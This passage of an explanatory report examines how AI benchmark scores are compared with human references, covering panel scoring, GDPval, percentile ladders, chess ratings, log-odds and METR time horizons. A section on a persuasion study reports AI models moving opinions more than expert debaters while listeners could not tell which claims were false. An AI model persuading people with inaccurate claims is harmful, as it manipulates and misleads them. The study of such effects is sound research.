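The human panel scores 100% by construction. Between two and ten people attempted each task, and the test makers dropped any task that fewer than two of them solved. The panel can therefore score 100% even if no individual comes close. This is a good way to show, as intended, that people without training can solve every task. Using the panel's score as a threshold for a single model is closer to testing whether the model can match the best answers from a small group.

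Two related studies show how the panel score depends on the rules for keeping and counting tasks. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of analogies, also checked whether at least two people solved each task, but kept the tasks that failed this test. Individuals averaged 69% and the panel scored 96%. One of the failed tasks required Kepler's second law of planetary motion, which only one of its six participants knew. *H-ARC* (2024) gave each task from the original ARC benchmark to about ten people recruited online. Of these tasks, 98.8% were solved by at least one person and just over 90% by at least three.

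Pooling helps machines too. In the first ARC competition, in 2020, the best program solved 20% of the hidden tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%. Comparing a human panel with a single program leaves out this gain.

### Faults in "superhuman" language benchmarks

By 2023 AI systems had passed the human scores on many tests of language understanding, and some researchers had begun to call those tests solved. Tedeschi and colleagues examined where the human scores came from. They concentrated on SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension with questions about Wikipedia articles, and SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks and two diagnostic sets. *SuperGLUE* (2019) reported that models based on Google's language model BERT trailed people by nearly 20 points when the suite was released. Four years later the human score was eighth on the SuperGLUE leaderboard.

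The table shows five of the tasks, with the best score among the five leading systems.

| Task | People | Best system | How researchers obtained the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 89.0 | 92.4 | Majority vote of five workers on 100 items |
| MultiRC (questions about several sentences) | 81.8 | 89.6 | Combined votes of four people on 166 items |
| ReCoRD (reading with common-sense knowledge) | 91.7 | 96.4 | 2,257 crowd workers at about $3.60 an hour |
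| RTE (whether one statement follows from another) | 93.6 | 96.0 | Majority vote of five workers on 500 items |
| WiC (whether a word has the same meaning twice) | 80.0 | 77.7 | Average of individual scores on 300 items |

People and systems mostly answered different sets of questions. On BoolQ, people answered 100 items, about 3% of the test, while the systems answered all of it. With a sample that small, the standard error of the human score is about 3 points, roughly the size of the systems' lead, so chance could account for the whole difference.

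The methods of scoring people also varied. On most SuperGLUE tasks the human score comes from a majority vote, but on WiC it is an average of individual scores. For the first version of SQuAD, researchers compared one worker's answer with the answers of two others. If one worker marked "Duke William" and the others marked "William", exact matching counted that as a human mistake. Tedeschi and colleagues think this probably understated human performance on that version, where the best systems led by 8.3 points.

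Some official answers were wrong. One BoolQ item asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The official answer is yes, although the passage calls shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. A MultiRC item asks what affects a change in an object's motion, and its answer key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A careful reader loses points on items like these, but a system trained on similar items may not, because it can learn patterns in the choices made by the people who wrote the data, including their mistakes.

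Tedeschi and colleagues cite direct evidence that systems use such patterns. BERT came close to human accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but scored at or below chance on data in which the usual verbal cues pointed to the wrong answer. Some systems did surprisingly well at this task without seeing the first sentence.

Most of these faults lower the human score or raise the systems' scores, but majority voting raises the human score above that of a typical individual. Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman language ability, and that the existing tests can't establish the opposite either. Their audit is still useful for identifying the flaws a human score may have, but it is a poor guide to what current models can do because the systems it examined are now several generations old.

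They mostly recommend that researchers treat human participants as carefully as they treat models, by training them properly, paying them well, and reporting who they were, how many took part and how they worked. They also recommend publishing each person's answers, so that others can recompute the human score as an average, a vote or a best result.

Wei and colleagues reviewed human references in AI evaluations in 2025. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's summary, they found that existing references lack the rigour and documentation needed to support comparisons between people and AI. The review includes a checklist for collecting and reporting human scores. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, draws on it to judge whether a paper's human comparison is adequate. *Frontier Lag* treats a rigorous comparison as necessary but not sufficient for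 interpreting a claim about ability, since the researchers may also have tested an outdated model or set it up badly.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) has a comparable list for companies that report tests of their models' chemical and biological knowledge. A company should state how many people took the test, how it recruited them, and what qualifications and resources they had. It should also report any differences between the human and AI tests. If it has no human score, it should explain why and offer another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement. Few of the scores in this section come with all of this information.

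### Percentile thresholds

Instead of choosing a group and taking its average, one can choose a position within the group. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known by the rest of its title, "Levels of AGI", define a ladder of this kind:

| Level | Required performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
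| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question. For writing in English, the comparison group is people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, and it may be higher or lower on the rest. In September 2023 the paper placed ChatGPT at Level 1 overall, although it considered leading language models competent at short essays and simple coding. (Level 5 sets no margin above the best person, which other definitions of superhuman ability do.)

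Each percentile gives the formula a different threshold. Suppose skilled adults' scores on a test are normally distributed, with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and the baseline is the 25% earned by guessing. The thresholds for Competent (50th percentile), Expert (90th) and Exceptional (99th) are then about 70%, 83% and 93%. A model that scores 80% has closed 122% of the distance to Competent, 95% to Expert and 81% to Exceptional.

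Estimating a high percentile takes many more people than estimating an average. A random sample of 20 skilled adults has an 18% chance of including anyone in the top 1% of the population. With 100 people the chance is 63%, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. Most human references in AI come from far smaller groups, so a claim that a model is at the 99th percentile usually relies on an assumption about the shape of the distribution of human scores. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the highest score in the sample because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

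Google DeepMind has also changed the comparison group. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and would report the share of them that a system outperforms in each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead uses the "well-educated adult". The choice of group matters most for specialised skills. The median adult with a secondary education probably can't program, so a model could pass the median of that sample on a programming test and still be worse than nearly everyone who programs for a living. Restricting the sample to skilled people would change much less for attention or memory, which everyone uses.

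### What matching professionals shows

A model that passes a human reference has scored higher than those people did on those tasks under those conditions. Many readers infer from this that the model can do the people's jobs. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark is a good case for examining that inference, because OpenAI made an unusual effort to use real work.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the American economy, all done mostly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the model's product with the human expert's without being told which was which, though they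 could sometimes guess from the style. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

Graders here compare the model's work with a human expert's, so the natural threshold is a tie. In the original study, they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the professionals by February 2026.

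Two features of the scoring make models look closer to parity than they are. First, ties count as successes, so a model exactly as good as the professionals scores above 50%. If graders called a fifth of all comparisons ties, such a model would win 40%, tie 20% and score 60%. Second, graders make mistakes, and two of them agreed only 71% of the time. Random mistakes pull every result toward 50%, though not past it. If graders erred a fifth of the time, a model that is really better in 30% of cases would appear to win 38%.

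Epoch AI argues that GDPval has failed as an early sign of automation, because models reached parity within months while the economic effects of AI stayed muted. It attributes this to benchmarks needing clean tasks with clear endings, whereas real jobs are full of messy ones. The writer tried three tasks from his own job on the AI agents of early 2026. One agent rebuilt an interactive web page for an economic model, but many of the results were wrong. Another drafted an article with so many small errors that he would rather have started again. When asked to copy a finished article from one website to another, which takes him about two hours, the agents garbled or invented the footnotes. Three tasks from one person are weak evidence, and models have improved a lot since, but none of these failures would show up in a test that supplies all the materials and requires only a single file.

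The GDPval paper acknowledges much of this. The benchmark's tasks exclude physical labour, communication between people, proprietary software and knowledge that nobody has written down. GPT-5 did worse when the instructions were cut to less than half their length, mainly because it had trouble working out the context. The paper also predicts slow economic effects whatever the models can do, since electricity and computers took decades to spread. Small economic effects after a few months are therefore weak evidence that the benchmark measured the wrong thing.

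A test can be valid for the tasks it contains without predicting what happens to jobs. Margondai and colleagues argue that AI has surpassed human experts on tasks with clear limits and instructions, while people keep an advantage in long projects that demand high reliability. A commenter objected to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab that models can't really have surpassed average people and experts, since employers still hire both. The Lab replied that the models had done better than real experts on particular sets of closed questions, which does not mean that they could replace those experts.

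GDPval's own figures help to explain how parity on tasks can have little economic effect. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task, by the experts' own estimates, and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. (The estimates are uncertain. The median in the original data is 5 hours, while later annotations in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) put it at 2.34 hours.) Suppose that an expert asks the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task personally whenever the model's version is worse. If the model takes m minutes and produces the better version with probability w, the expected time is

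T = m + 109 + (1 − w) × 404.

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate (w) of 39%, which gives T ≈ 360 minutes. It produced a file 90 times as fast as the expert, but made the expert only 1.12 times as fast at finishing the job. This arrangement saves time once w exceeds about 28%. The savings rise steadily with w, reaching 22% of the expert's time at parity (w = 50%). A model that won every comparison would save only 72% if someone still had to check its work.

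## Superhuman thresholds: beyond the best person

An AI system can outscore a sample of experts and still be worse than the best person in the field. Measuring progress toward superhuman ability requires a threshold above human performance, but the term "superhuman" leaves open whose performance the threshold must exceed and by how much.

### Four meanings of "superhuman"

In the weakest sense, a superhuman system is better than most people. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for AI that reaches the 99th percentile of skilled adults, which is Level 4 on Google DeepMind's scale. In a field of 100,000 skilled people, 1,000 would still outperform a system exactly at that percentile.

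Level 5 of the ladder requires a system to be better than every individual, by however small a margin.

A stricter comparison is with the best team. In *From AGI to ASI*, another Google DeepMind paper, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reserve "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system would have to do better in about a tenth of the time. They fix the date because people become more capable as their tools improve, which would keep raising the human score. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence by building one and using it. Nobody can assemble such a group, so this threshold has no measured score.

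Other definitions require a wide margin. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He attached no number to "greatly", so anyone using the formula for P has to choose a margin d and set the threshold at t = h + d, where h is the best human score.

### A margin counted in standard errors

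Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes a statistical margin. For each domain, he divides the system's lead over a group of experts by the standard error of that lead:

m = (A − H) / (s / √n).

A and H are the average scores of the system and the experts, s is the standard deviation of the differences between their scores on each task, and n is the number of tasks. The standard error estimates how much the average lead would vary across new sets of similar tasks. To count as superintelligent, a system must reach a preset value of m, for example 2, in every domain, and must also meet conditions on cost, coordination and self-improvement. If the system and the experts were equally good, chance would produce an m of 2 or more about 2% of the time.

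Because n is in the formula, a small lead can produce a large m. Suppose s is 20 points:

| Lead (points) | Tasks | Standard error | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 400 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 20 | 25 | 4 | 5 |

A 2-point lead over 10,000 tasks has twice the m of a 20-point lead over 25 tasks. So m measures how strong the evidence is that the system is ahead, and one can't calculate the size of the lead from m without the standard error. Dividing the lead by s alone gives 0.1 for the 2-point lead and 1 for the 20-point lead, and this figure doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

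The rule also makes the threshold depend on the number of tasks. If the experts average 70%, requiring an m of 2 puts t at 78% with 25 tasks and at 72% with 400. With a baseline of zero, a model that scores 72% has closed 92% of the distance on the 25-task test and all of it on the 400-task test. A better rule for Bostrom's sense would fix d in advance and require the lead to exceed it by two standard errors. With d at 10 points and 400 tasks, the system would need a lead of 12 points.

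The standard error accounts for the choice of tasks but not for the choice of experts. For example, the two groups of experts who took GPQA Diamond scored more than 11 points apart. If a test maker recruits the weaker group, adding a thousand questions will raise a leading model's m without making the comparison fairer.

### Manheim's argument that people may not be able to tell

Any margin needs a score that keeps rising as systems improve beyond people. David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, argues that many fields have no such score. He uses "superhuman" to mean far better than the top humans, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

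1. Most tests of AI depend on human judgement. Experts write the answers, label the data or grade the results.
2. Such a test ranks systems correctly only while the experts are better than the systems. After that, a system may lose points for being right where the experts are wrong. If the top people already get full marks, a much better system can only tie with them.
3. Some fields have a measure that doesn't depend on expert opinion, such as the result of a game, a proof that someone can check, or a count of accidents. Many fields don't.
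4. Abilities that systems develop in the fields with such a measure can carry over to the fields without one.

Systems could therefore become superhuman in many fields without anyone being able to tell. Manheim adds that this should worry people when the abilities are dangerous.

The second step needs qualifying because people can often recognise a better answer than they could have produced. A doctor who missed a tumour may see it once somebody points to it, so human grading can remain useful somewhat beyond human performance. But this works only if the grader can follow the reason for the answer. In Manheim's harder case, a system assesses a patient's condition better than doctors do and therefore prescribes a drug they would avoid. The doctors would reject the advice and mark it as an error.

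### Chess, scans and proofs

Chess ratings can measure programs that play better than any person, because the ratings come from the results of games and programs can play one another. Manheim imagines evaluators in 1970 who instead ask grandmasters to grade the programs' moves. Those grades would have ranked the programs well for decades, but by the late 1990s the moves that grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won.

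The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match didn't prove that it deserved the higher rating. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, estimates that computers overtook the best human player in 2006, when a program called Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 and Kasparov 2851. By July 2020 the best program had reached 3558. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the same Swedish list of computer ratings, which starts in 1984 with a machine rated 1631, but dates the crossing to 2005, with a program called Shredder 9.

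The table uses a beginner's rating of 800 as the baseline. One threshold is the highest human rating on record, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. The other is 400 points higher, an arbitrary margin.

| Year | Best program's rating | P, threshold 2882 | P, threshold 3282 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1631 | 40% | 33% |
| 2006 | 2902 | 101% | 85% |
| 2020 | 3558 | 132% | 111% |

Programs were better than the best person by 2006 and led by 676 points in 2020. No human judge could have measured how much the lead grew, because a grandmaster who loses every game can't easily tell a slightly stronger opponent from a vastly stronger one. The comparison assumes that a point on the Swedish list equals a point in human tournaments. A small misalignment could move the 2006 crossing by a year or two, but it could hardly account for the 2020 lead.

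The human record may also depend on chess programs. AI Impacts notes that Carlsen called the program AlphaZero his hero, and suspects that his peak rating would have been lower without programs to learn from. Bilalic and Vaci (2024), in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, examine 2.8 million decisions by elite players and suggest that AI has arguably improved human play. This hardly affects the date when programs crossed the threshold, because replacing Carlsen's peak of 2882 with Kasparov's 2851 raises Rybka's P only from 101% to 102%.

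Medical scans are closer to what Manheim has in mind. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scans show a cancer, and that the radiologists who label them find 80 and raise no false alarms. An AI system finds all 100, also without false alarms. When a test maker scores it against the radiologists' labels, it gets 980 scans right and 20 "wrong", or 98%. The radiologists get 100% by construction. A program that always answers "no cancer" would agree with 92% of the labels. With that as the baseline,

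P = (98 − 92) / (100 − 92) = 75%.

A perfect system appears to have closed only three quarters of the distance to the radiologists. If follow-up later shows which patients had cancer, the system's score becomes 100%, the radiologists' 98% and the baseline 90%, so P rises to 125%. That follow-up takes a year or more, and Manheim doubts that anyone will bother.

Even where outcomes are easy to count, they may not show the full extent of an ability. Manheim considers AI-driven cars safer than human drivers because they have fewer accidents. But the cars must obey speed limits, so nobody knows whether they would stay safer at much higher speeds.

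In mathematics, a proof checker can replace the human judge. Lean is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language, and it will accept a correct proof even if no person could have found it. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by AI, many formalised in Lean, and a proposed Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed of quantum computers. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original conjecture and decide whether the result is important.

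Lean can confirm that a system has proved something no person had proved before, but it can't measure how far ahead of people the system is. On a set of unsolved problems, the best human score and the score from guessing are both zero, so the distance t − b is zero and P is undefined. One can still rank systems by how many of the problems they have solved, but, as in chess without ratings, the ranking doesn't provide an agreed distance from the best person.

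### Persuasion

Persuasion is a good field for asking whether "superhuman" has a definite meaning, because researchers can measure how far people change their minds, even though persuasion has no rules or answer key. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute.

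In the first three experiments, a listener rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, exchanged typed messages with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told listeners whether the persuader was a person or one of six leading AI models. The researchers compared the change in rating with the change after a non-political chat with an AI.

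The study gave the human experts a good chance. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

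The AI models moved listeners by about 12.9 points on average. With the non-political chat as the baseline and each human group in turn as the threshold, P comes out as follows:

| Human persuaders | People | Change in listeners' ratings (points) | P for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 274% |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 187% |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 179% |
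| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 155% |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 133% |

In text, then, AI persuades better than most people. The evidence that it beats the best individual is also good, though less direct. The highest of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 4 points below the AI average. But a debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, which is too few to measure one person precisely, and the statistical model pulls such uncertain estimates toward the group average. Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. The study didn't test teams, so it doesn't show whether AI would beat a group that wrote its messages together.

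Whether the margin is wide depends on how one measures it. The lead over the uncoached debaters was 4.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.8. Dividing the lead by its standard error gives an m of about 6, three times Chojecki's example value, but 4.6 points is less than a twentieth of the rating scale. The margin looks larger among listeners who initially opposed a proposal. Of these, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the human groups.

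The lead also depends on speed. AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. They attribute the advantage mainly to the number of factual claims AI could fit into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 under the limits. A campaign deciding whether to use AI would benefit from its speed, so the result without limits is the relevant one. The result with limits is the better test of whether AI argues better word for word.

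In the fourth experiment, listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

These leads had shrunk when the researchers asked the listeners again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. If the threshold is lasting persuasion, AI is still ahead on opinions, but by only 1.5 points.

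The study covers only text conversations between strangers, so it leaves out persuasion by voice, on video or face to face, and persuasion by friends, doctors and others whom the listener already trusts. The listeners had chosen to take part in paid online research, and the donation involved at most £1. Anyone who claims that AI is superhuman at persuasion should therefore limit the claim to text conversations between strangers, and still say which people the AI beat.

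The results also bear on Manheim's argument. Persuasion has no human ceiling when researchers measure it by its effect on listeners, so they can measure the size of AI's lead. The quality of the arguments is harder to measure. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05), so a test that relied on them to judge accuracy would have failed. Expert fact-checkers might have done better.

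### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts (2020) estimated how long machines took to go from beginner to top player level in four games, and from untrained to trained human level in image recognition.

| Field | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Draughts (checkers) | Beginner, about 1956 | Near the world champion's level, 1994 | About 38 |
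| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Victory over the top-ranked player, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner, 1998 | High professional, 2018 | About 21 |
| ImageNet, a test of image recognition | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

Some of the starting dates are guesses. AI Impacts takes the 1957 chess rating from a diagram whose source it couldn't find. For some tasks in *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a later project on the same question, nobody knows when machines passed amateurs because researchers had tested programs only against experts.

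The end points differ even more because each uses its own definition of "superhuman". AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) reports that a program called Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. Six draws suggest equality at most, but AI Impacts lists 1994 as the year draughts programs became superhuman.

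For Go, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, makes a more careful case. The program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match in May 2017, which is too short to prove much. But a version from October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If one assumes, as rating systems do, that the odds multiply, the October version would be level with Ke Jie even if he could have beaten the May version 89% of the time:

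(11 / 89) × (89 / 11) = 1.

The May version had won all three of its games against him, so it was very probably stronger than that, and 2017 is a reasonable date.

AI Impacts describes the endpoint of AI progress in StarCraft in two different ways. The summary in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) gives the level reached after 21 years as "high professional human level", while the table by Korzekwa (2020) describes the same 21 years as "Beginner to superhuman". If superhuman means better than the best player, 21 years may be too short an estimate of the time from beginner to superhuman.

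In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), machines took three years to go from an untrained person's level to a trained person's. That is a much shorter distance than the one to a champion's level. Machines had needed more than 14 years to reach the untrained person's level.

Chess programs kept improving after they passed the best human players. By the ratings above, the best program gained about 58 points a year from 1984 to 2006 and 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. Part of the gain came from faster computers. The 1984 machine ran at 4 megahertz, and the leading program of 2020 ran on a 3.6 gigahertz machine, 900 times as fast.

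The games are a poor guide to how quickly current models will cross the range in other fields. On GPQA, GPT-4 already scored above the non-experts, and only two years later GPT-5.2 scored above both groups of experts. That is far faster than in any of the games, although the average expert is again a much lower threshold than the best person in the world.

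## Distance: what equal steps of progress mean

P is meaningful as a fraction only if a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which depends on the type of scale.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only the order of things. Finishing places in a race show who beat whom, but the gap between first and second may be a hundredth of a second and the gap between second and third a full minute. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale, since warming from 20° to 30° is the same change as warming from 30° to 40°. But its zero is just the point where water freezes, so 20° isn't twice as hot as 10°. A ratio scale, such as length in metres or time in hours, has equal steps and a true zero, so one value can be twice another.

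The phrase "half the distance closed" needs at least an interval scale, while "twice as capable" needs a ratio scale. P can do without a true zero because the baseline b takes its place. Suppose someone changes both the unit and the zero, so that each old score x becomes mx + c. Then

((ms + c) − (mb + c)) / ((mt + c) − (mb + c)) = m(s − b) / m(t − b) = P.

For example, water heated from 20 °C toward 100 °C is halfway there at 60 °C. In Fahrenheit the three temperatures are 68°, 212° and 140°, so the water has warmed 72 of the 144 degrees, which is again one half.

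A curved transformation, such as a logarithm or a square, doesn't cancel in this way. It keeps the order of the scores but stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Compressing the upper part of the scale, as a logarithm does, raises P for a model between the baseline and the threshold, and stretching the upper part, as a square does, lowers P.

If a test only ranks performance, any transformation of its scores that preserves the ranking is equally valid. One could set the baseline to 0, the threshold to 1 and the model's score to any number in between, so P could be 0.01 or 0.99. The test would show only that the model is somewhere between the baseline and the threshold.

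### Percentages and log-odds

Take a test with a baseline of 20%, a model that scores 80% and a threshold of 95%. In raw scores,

P = (80 − 20) / (95 − 20) = 60/75 = 0.80.

The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. The three scores become

20%: ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.386

80%: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.386

95%: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.944

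and the fraction closed is

P = (1.386 + 1.386) / (2.944 + 1.386) = 0.64.

The model had one success for every four failures at the baseline and now has four successes for every failure, so its odds have grown 16-fold. To reach 95% it needs 19 successes for every failure, another factor of 4.75. The last 15 points are a fifth of the distance in raw scores but more than a third in log-odds, because the model must eliminate three quarters of its remaining failures.

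Converting scores to log-odds can also raise P. With a baseline of 1%, a score of 10% and a threshold of 50%, P is 18% in raw scores and 52% in log-odds.

The better scale depends on what the test is for. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, contrasts an autopilot with a system that makes scientific breakthroughs. An autopilot that works 95% of the time is about as useless as one that works 80% of the time, and only gains in the last fractions of a percent matter. A system that made breakthroughs in even a few percent of its attempts would be transformative. Log-odds suit the autopilot better than raw scores do, though they may still give too much weight to the early gains.

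Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%. If the threshold is a perfect score, every model that falls short of it has closed 0% of the distance. Using log-odds therefore requires a baseline above 0% and a threshold below 100%, which rules out several of the pairs used in earlier sections.

### Elo and the odds of winning

The chess ratings in the previous section belong to the Elo system, which turns a difference in rating into a chance of winning:

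chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points gives a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, whether the players are beginners or champions. (One of Lewis's readers points out that the formula gives the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing in games with draws.) Elo is therefore an interval scale for the odds of winning, and is the log-odds scale in another unit. If each benchmark question counts as a game between the model and the test, the first example above again gives a P of 0.64.

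Each rating corresponds to a Bradley–Terry strength, which is proportional to 10^(rating / 400). Strength is a ratio scale, because doubling it doubles the odds of winning against every opponent. The two scales describe the same games but give very different values of P. The table uses the earlier baseline of 800 and a threshold of 2882, Magnus Carlsen's record rating.

| Year | Best program's rating | P in Elo points | P in strength |
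|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1631 | 40% | 0.07% |
| 2006 | 2902 | 101% | 112% |
| 2020 | 3558 | 132% | about 4,900% |

Chess programs pass the human record in the same year on both scales. But by 1984 they had covered two fifths of the distance on one scale and less than a thousandth on the other, and we could not tell from more chess results which figure is right.

Lewis thinks the odds of winning are a good measure of skill in games, because being good at a game is almost the same as winning it. He has doubts even about chess, since a program that never loses to people is not infinitely better than they are. Outside games, the odds depend on how sharply a contest separates the competitors. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while an employer who can detect only differences of 50% or more will choose almost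 at random. Alice's odds against Bob are far better with the first employer, though the difference in their productivity is the same. Similarly, a model that beats another in 999 of 1,000 coding contests need not be 999 times as good at coding.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures models in a more familiar unit, time. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do a task that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

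*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR calculates it. The paper uses 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people about a second and the longest about 30 hours. One three-second task was to pick out a particular kind of program file from four file names. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times as fast.

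METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed more than 800 of their attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length t of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timings. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and METR marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

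The last step fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0%, to the model's success rate:

p = σ((log h − log t) × β), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The fit finds two numbers for each model, h and β. With natural logarithms, the formula is equivalent to

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β.

When a task's length t equals h, a model has a 50% chance of success, so h is its 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. At that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed at 12-minute tasks 80% of the time and at five-hour tasks 20% of the time.

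The method resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. But METR estimates a task's difficulty from the time people need to complete it, not from how often models fail it, so one model's horizon doesn't depend on which other models METR has tested.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results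 on the rest.

The horizon also depends on which people METR times. On a small set of repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours.

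### A tenth or seven tenths of the way to a month

Kwa and colleagues use one working month, or 167 hours, as a milestone. New employees begin to finish their training and do useful work after about that long, and an AI that outperformed most knowledgeable people given a month for any task would exceed them at such things as founding companies and making scientific discoveries. (METR's tasks cover only software and research, so a one-month horizon on them would show less than that.)

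METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-4, released in 2023, at 3.5 minutes, and that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in 2026, at no less than 16 hours. With GPT-4 as the baseline and 167 hours as the threshold, the fraction closed in hours is

P = (16 − 0.058) / (167 − 0.058) ≈ 0.10.

In log-hours, it is

P = (ln 16 − ln 0.058) / (ln 167 − ln 0.058) ≈ 0.71.

The logarithmic figure is based on the number of doublings. It takes 11.5 doublings to get from 3.5 minutes to 167 hours, and Mythos Preview had made at least 8.1 of them. Each doubling adds about 9 percentage points to P. Measured in hours, the final doubling, from 83.5 to 167, is half the distance, so a model one doubling from the threshold has closed only the other half.

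The speed of the people METR times also affects the two figures differently. If METR had timed experts who finished every task in a fifth of the time, every model's horizon would be a fifth as long, but the threshold would still be 167 hours. P would fall from 10% to 2% in hours, but only from 71% to 59% in log-hours.

### Measurements above 16 hours

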